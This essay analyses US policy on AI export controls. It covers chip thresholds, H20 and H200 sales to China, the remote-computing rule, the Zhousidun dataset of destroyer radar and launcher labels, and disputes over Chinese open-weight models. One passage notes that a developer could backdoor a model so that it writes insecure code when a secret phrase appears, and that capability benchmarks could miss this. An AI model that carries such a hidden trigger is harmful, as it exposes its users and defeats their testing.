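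*Whack-a-Chip* does not answer this directly. The best reply comes from *The LLM Mirage*, which focuses on specific military uses and argues that a small model that can find a target is dangerous however far ahead American language models are. The disagreement therefore depends on the purpose of the controls. Efficiency gains don't defeat controls meant to preserve a lead, but controls meant to keep China from building any useful military AI were never likely to succeed.

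Computing power also limits how many copies of a model can run and how long each can work on a problem. Just Security argued that this would matter more as AI systems took on the work of employees. For running large models, the H20 was a bigger gap in the controls than its score suggests, because that work depends heavily on memory. This supports measuring memory as well as arithmetic, in line with the 2023 essay's recommendation to fit the limits to the type of work. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 and for chips with similar memory speed or connections, but that summer it agreed to grant licences.

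Results since then are mixed. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. That counts against claims that the controls secured a lasting lead, but nobody knows how narrow the gap would be without them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees with Gupta that policy focuses too much on hardware, but accepts evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources and recommends compute thresholds as one of several layers of control. The controls make rivals buy several times as many chips for the same job, so "futility" is too strong a word.

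### From the diffusion framework to the H200

The January 2025 rule on model weights, the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", also extended the chip controls to most of the world. It gave close allies easy access to advanced chips, denied it to countries such as China and set quotas for the rest. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025 but left its text in the regulations for another 18 months.

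In December 2025 the administration went further and approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers. The H200 has more memory than an H100 and the same arithmetic speed, which puts it at more than three times the 4,800 limit. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the government charges a 25% tariff on the Taiwan-made chips when they pass through the United States on their way to China.

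*The LLM Mirage* uses this history as its main evidence that officials bargain away controls that aren't tied to a defined harm. When the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion framework, it cited burdens on companies and damage to diplomacy but did not discuss the misuse the rule was meant to prevent. Gupta and Reddie argue that the H200 decision became a negotiation over revenue and competitiveness because officials had no test to meet before relaxing the rules.

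However, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of the rules, had named harms in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It listed weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and also mentioned China's goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. But the US government lacked a way to tell how much a given chip sale would contribute to any of these, so Gupta and Reddie's point holds in a narrower form.

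Events in 2026 support their account of bargaining. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the bureau's head had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faced criticism for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments replied that they had been investigating the company since 2024.

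A definition may not have prevented this. A president who wants a trade deal can accept a well-defined risk as easily as a vague one. A published test would make the decision harder to defend, but only a law requiring officials to apply the test could stop it. Bills in the Senate would constrain the bargaining more directly by letting Congress review licences for advanced chips.

China became the main obstacle to H200 sales. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips arrived only in August, under Chinese import licences. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 waited in Hong Kong. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in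 sales to China of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Neither the 2023 essay nor *Whack-a-Chip* had anticipated that China would turn away chips that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell.

The United States then tightened its rules again with a regulation on rented computing, in force since 19 November 2026. Gupta's group had listed rented computing two years earlier as a way around the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence. The same regulation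 finally removed most of the diffusion framework. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards stricter controls, despite the reversals.

The new rule still relies on the chip score. It defines "significant" as a total score of more than 12 million for the chips that serve such customers, which is about 760 H200s. On the same assumptions as before, a cluster just under that limit could train Hunyuan-Large in about four and a half months.

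## Open models: what they reveal and whether to restrict them

Gupta's group could investigate Tencent's chips only because Tencent had published some of its code. A developer can publish a model's code (the software for training and running it), its weights, or the data it learned from, and many release only some of these. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, a study about open data, that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma come with weights but without training data. Gupta's arguments against restricting software are mostly about code, while the political dispute of 2026 is about weights.

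### The Zhousidun dataset

In August 2023, researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found an image dataset called Zhousidun on Roboflow, a website where people share datasets and train models. The name means "Zeus's Shield" and is a Chinese nickname for Aegis, the radar and missile system on US Navy destroyers. Most of the 608 images show American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. Gupta's group used hull numbers to identify 48 American ships and 13 from Japan, South Korea, Norway, Spain and Australia.

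Datasets for ship detection usually have one box around each ship. The Zhousidun dataset has boxes around the radars on both sides of the superstructure and the missile launchers near the bow and stern. A model trained on these labels could help a small drone hit the radar, which might be less escalatory than attacking the whole ship. It might also better distinguish destroyers from other vessels, because it would detect parts that the others lack.

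To find out how useful the data was, the group used it to train YOLOv8, a free object detector popular in industry. They thought it unlikely that any state had better models than the public ones. If they were right, training a public model on a rival's data gives a fair idea of what the rival could build. They tested the detector on 51 images from the dataset and on simulated pictures of a destroyer at sea, as seen from a small drone or a satellite.

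The score was mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. A predicted box counts as correct if it shares at least half of the total area that it and the true box cover. The detector also gives each box a confidence level. Keeping only the most confident boxes usually raises precision but lowers recall, and accepting doubtful ones does the reverse. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off:

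AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r, and mAP is the mean of AP over the types of object.

| Test images | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhousidun's own test set | 0.926 | – | – |
| Simulated, all angles | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Simulated, oblique angles | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Simulated, satellite-like angles | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

In the simulated images, the detector found only about a quarter of the radars and launchers, although 87% of its detections were right. From satellite-like angles it missed more than four in five. (The mAP can be higher than the recall because it covers all confidence levels, while the precision and recall in the table describe one.)

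Gupta and colleagues concluded that no military would be likely to field such a model. They dismissed the score of 0.926 as unrealistic because the test set consisted of the same kind of media photographs and Google Earth screenshots as the training set. In the simulated test, the angle may not explain the whole drop, because a detector trained on photographs may do worse on any computer-generated picture. Gupta and colleagues were still impressed by what they had achieved with a few hundred images from the web. They expected a small number of real photographs to make the weak model powerful, but they did not test this.

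They could trace the dataset only to an account whose name pointed to ShanghaiTech University. Its creator could have been a university researcher, a navy scientist or an undergraduate hoping for a job in the defence industry. They suspected that it was published by accident. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie dropped this caution and wrote that the dataset was created to train a model for targeting US and allied destroyers. They cite only the 2024 study and give no new evidence for the firmer wording.

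A leaked dataset shows a rival's minimum capability. China's navy has its own sensors, and the authors acknowledge that Zhousidun doesn't represent them. Assuming that states have nothing better than public models is reasonable for ship detectors but less so for large language models, because many leading developers keep their best weights private.

The group also published the code and weights of its own detector. Gupta and Reddie's 2026 definition of AI weaponization covers systems that "low-resource modifications" would make harmful. A detector that needs only a few more photographs to become powerful comes close to meeting that definition. The group would probably argue that anyone could train the same model from the public images, so releasing the weights added little risk. That argument would be consistent with *Data-Centric AI Governance*, in which Gupta and colleagues ask regulators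 to consider how much risk AI adds to that of existing technology. They note, for instance, that chemists have used computers to discover drugs since the 1980s.

### The case against restricting software

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues advised the United States against restricting AI software, partly because civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Their example is Gupta's xView3 project, where controls on finding warships would also limit the search for illegal fishing boats. That is a real drawback, but export rules already cover many dual-use goods, including chips. The two uses are also easier to separate than the example suggests, because a government could restrict labelled images of warships while leaving the fishing model unrestricted.

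Their other argument is legal. They write that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, established in *Bernstein v. United States* that the First Amendment protects code as speech. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share Snuffle, an encryption algorithm he had developed, but US export rules restricted encryption software. In May 1999 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one in his favour.

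On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the panel's ruling in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then replaced the rules, and the court sent the case back without deciding it. *Whack-a-Chip* therefore relies on an opinion that is no longer binding precedent. The principle still has support from another federal appeals court. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

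Weights are a harder case than source code. Gupta's group reasons that AI is also "code", but a legal analysis in Lawfare rejects this comparison on the grounds that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights only instruct a machine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, maintains that code is still speech and adds that people need AI tools to express themselves. This second argument doesn't depend on anyone reading the weights, but it applies to closed models as much as to open ones.

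The speech argument is therefore stronger for code than for weights, though even code has limited protection. A rule limited to models that had shown a dangerous ability in tests would probably be easier to defend in court than a general ban. The January 2025 diffusion framework avoided the problem by exempting open weights from its export limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the exemption because it judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time.

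### The Hawley bill

Gupta's most direct statement on open-source AI and China came a few weeks later. After DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing AI from China or exporting it there. He argued that any money or data going to Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, 2025). In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) accepted that China's military use of AI was a legitimate concern but argued that the bill would do more harm than good. They define open-source AI as codebases that anyone can use to train a model, so most of their argument is about code.

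American and Chinese programmers write much of this code together. Gupta and Reddie counted the lines of code contributed each day to common AI libraries and found that organisations in the United States, China and Europe all contribute. PyTorch, the most popular library for training neural networks, includes work by Chinese engineers. To comply with the import ban, an American company would have to trace the origin of every contribution. The export ban would affect anyone who shares code. If a researcher posted a program online and a Chinese university downloaded it, that would count as an export. Large companies might be able to screen downloads, but most start-ups and academics lack the resources.

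Gupta and Reddie also warned that a split would deprive the United States of useful contributions. Chinese engineers have developed MindSpore, a rival to PyTorch, and tuned it for Huawei's chips. Gupta and Reddie argue that the same effort could have made PyTorch faster on every kind of chip. This might have helped American users, but it would also have made Huawei's chips more attractive, weakening the chip controls. Their evidence that MindSpore is progressing as fast as PyTorch is again the amount of code, which is a poor measure of quality.

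They also misread one of their figures. They report that 19% of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author and 10% of Chinese papers have an American one, and suggest that Americans seek out Chinese colleagues more often than the reverse. But both percentages are based on the same joint papers, so they differ only because China publishes nearly twice as many AI papers.

Gupta and Reddie also objected that the bill's wording was broad enough to treat publicly available models as exports. Neither this article nor the papers set out when a government should stop a developer from publishing weights, but Gupta seems to oppose general bans and accept limits based on tests. In *The LLM Mirage*, he and Reddie propose that anyone who wants to deploy or export an advanced AI capability should first show that it doesn't materially increase risk. They would use benchmark results to set thresholds for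 software as well as hardware. In 2024, by contrast, Gupta's group thought it unlikely that the United States should control the spread of AI software at all.

The newer proposal would be hard on the small labs that Gupta and Reddie had defended against Hawley's bill, since they would have to prove their models safe. For open models, the test before release matters most, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw it if later tests reveal a danger.

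### Chinese open models in 2026

By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. This was the largest family of derivatives, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China. Luong describes a cycle in which free weights and low prices attract users, their use helps developers improve the models, and the improved models attract more users.

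On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs' examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies choose these models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customise. The chairs called using them a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

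Such a ban could reduce the risk of hidden flaws. For instance, a developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Gupta's work offers little help with this risk. His definition of weaponization is mainly about people who use AI to harm others, and his benchmarks measure what a model can do, so they could easily miss a flaw that only a secret phrase triggers. His defence of Chinese contributions to PyTorch doesn't apply to model weights either, because programmers can read a code contribution line by line before they accept it, but they can't read billions of weights that way.

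An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August makes the opposite case. The letter argues that many outside researchers can examine an open model, while a closed one can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Access to the weights helps researchers look for flaws, but they would learn more with the training data too. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta's group called for standard records of what each dataset contains and where it came from. Such records would be useful for Chinese models if their developers agreed to provide them and did so honestly.

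His arguments also leave open the risk of depending on Chinese developers. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) warn that wide use of Chinese open-weight models may change whom countries rely on for technology, and that the Chinese government may not support open weights forever. *The LLM Mirage* discusses only the dependence of poorer countries on software and computing services from richer ones. Open weights from any country could ease that dependence. If Beijing stopped new releases, a company could keep running a Chinese model it had already downloaded, but it would not get later versions.

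Gupta's arguments do support testing open models. The Trump administration has a voluntary safety review for AI models that apparently leaves out open-weight ones, both Chinese and American. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants to include them but opposes a ban. Gupta and Reddie's definition also supports including them, because it depends on what a system can do, not on how its developer distributes it. The government wouldn't need China's cooperation to test Chinese models, since it can download the weights. It could then keep risky models out of sensitive systems and prepare for the attacks they make easier.

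Others argue that restrictions help China. According to an article in Just Security, export controls may buy time but cannot determine who leads in AI when developers worldwide adapt open models. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls an American ban a mistake and wants the United States and its allies to build their own open models on a large scale. Gupta and Reddie make a similar case against the Hawley bill. But the argument is much stronger against limits on publishing American models than against the House chairs' proposal. Keeping Qwen out of federal contracts would not stop an American developer from releasing a competitor, and the chairs also want more American open models.

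### The June 2026 export order

The US government's most drastic step in 2026 affected two closed American models. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains that the department's letter covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals, which is called a "deemed export" when it happens inside the United States. Checking every user's citizenship would be very hard, which may be why the models went offline for everyone.

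The essay questions whether access to a model counts as an export. A user of a hosted model receives answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could invoke an exemption for widely distributed software. An open-weight model would fit this exemption better, since anyone can download it. The exemption would then give more protection to models that nobody can recall than to models that a developer can monitor and switch off.

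Gupta's work partly supports such an order, since his and Reddie's definition covers closed general models with dangerous cyber capabilities. But Gupta and Reddie would want test results to justify the restriction. The speech argument in *Whack-a-Chip* does little to help Anthropic, because it concerns the spread of software and the company had not published the weights.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models and showed the world that Washington has a "kill switch" for American AI. The shutdown lasted eighteen days, a short time in which to lose customers, and Chinese models were already popular in March. The damage to trust may last longer, because a foreign company that has lost a service overnight has good reason to prefer a model it can run itself.

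The R Street Institute also argues that restricting one model does not contain a capability. It cites a case in which several AI agents working together reproduced what the restricted model could do. Gupta's group similarly argued that better software can make up for weaker chips. The institute does not see the case as showing that open-source development adds risk, but it could equally support more caution, because if a group of open models can match a restricted one, their release deserves the same tests.

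Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the American and Chinese governments both signalled in July that they would limit open-weight models. The Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Uren wrote that the purpose was to protect investment in American frontier models. *The LLM Mirage*, by Gupta and Reddie, describes this kind of shift from security to industrial policy. Putting a company on the list would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models.

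China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as a ban on public release, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). CNAS points out that Beijing cannot control what happens to powerful models after their release. A ban would keep the newest Chinese models from American companies and deprive researchers like Gupta of the code and weights that show what Chinese developers can do.
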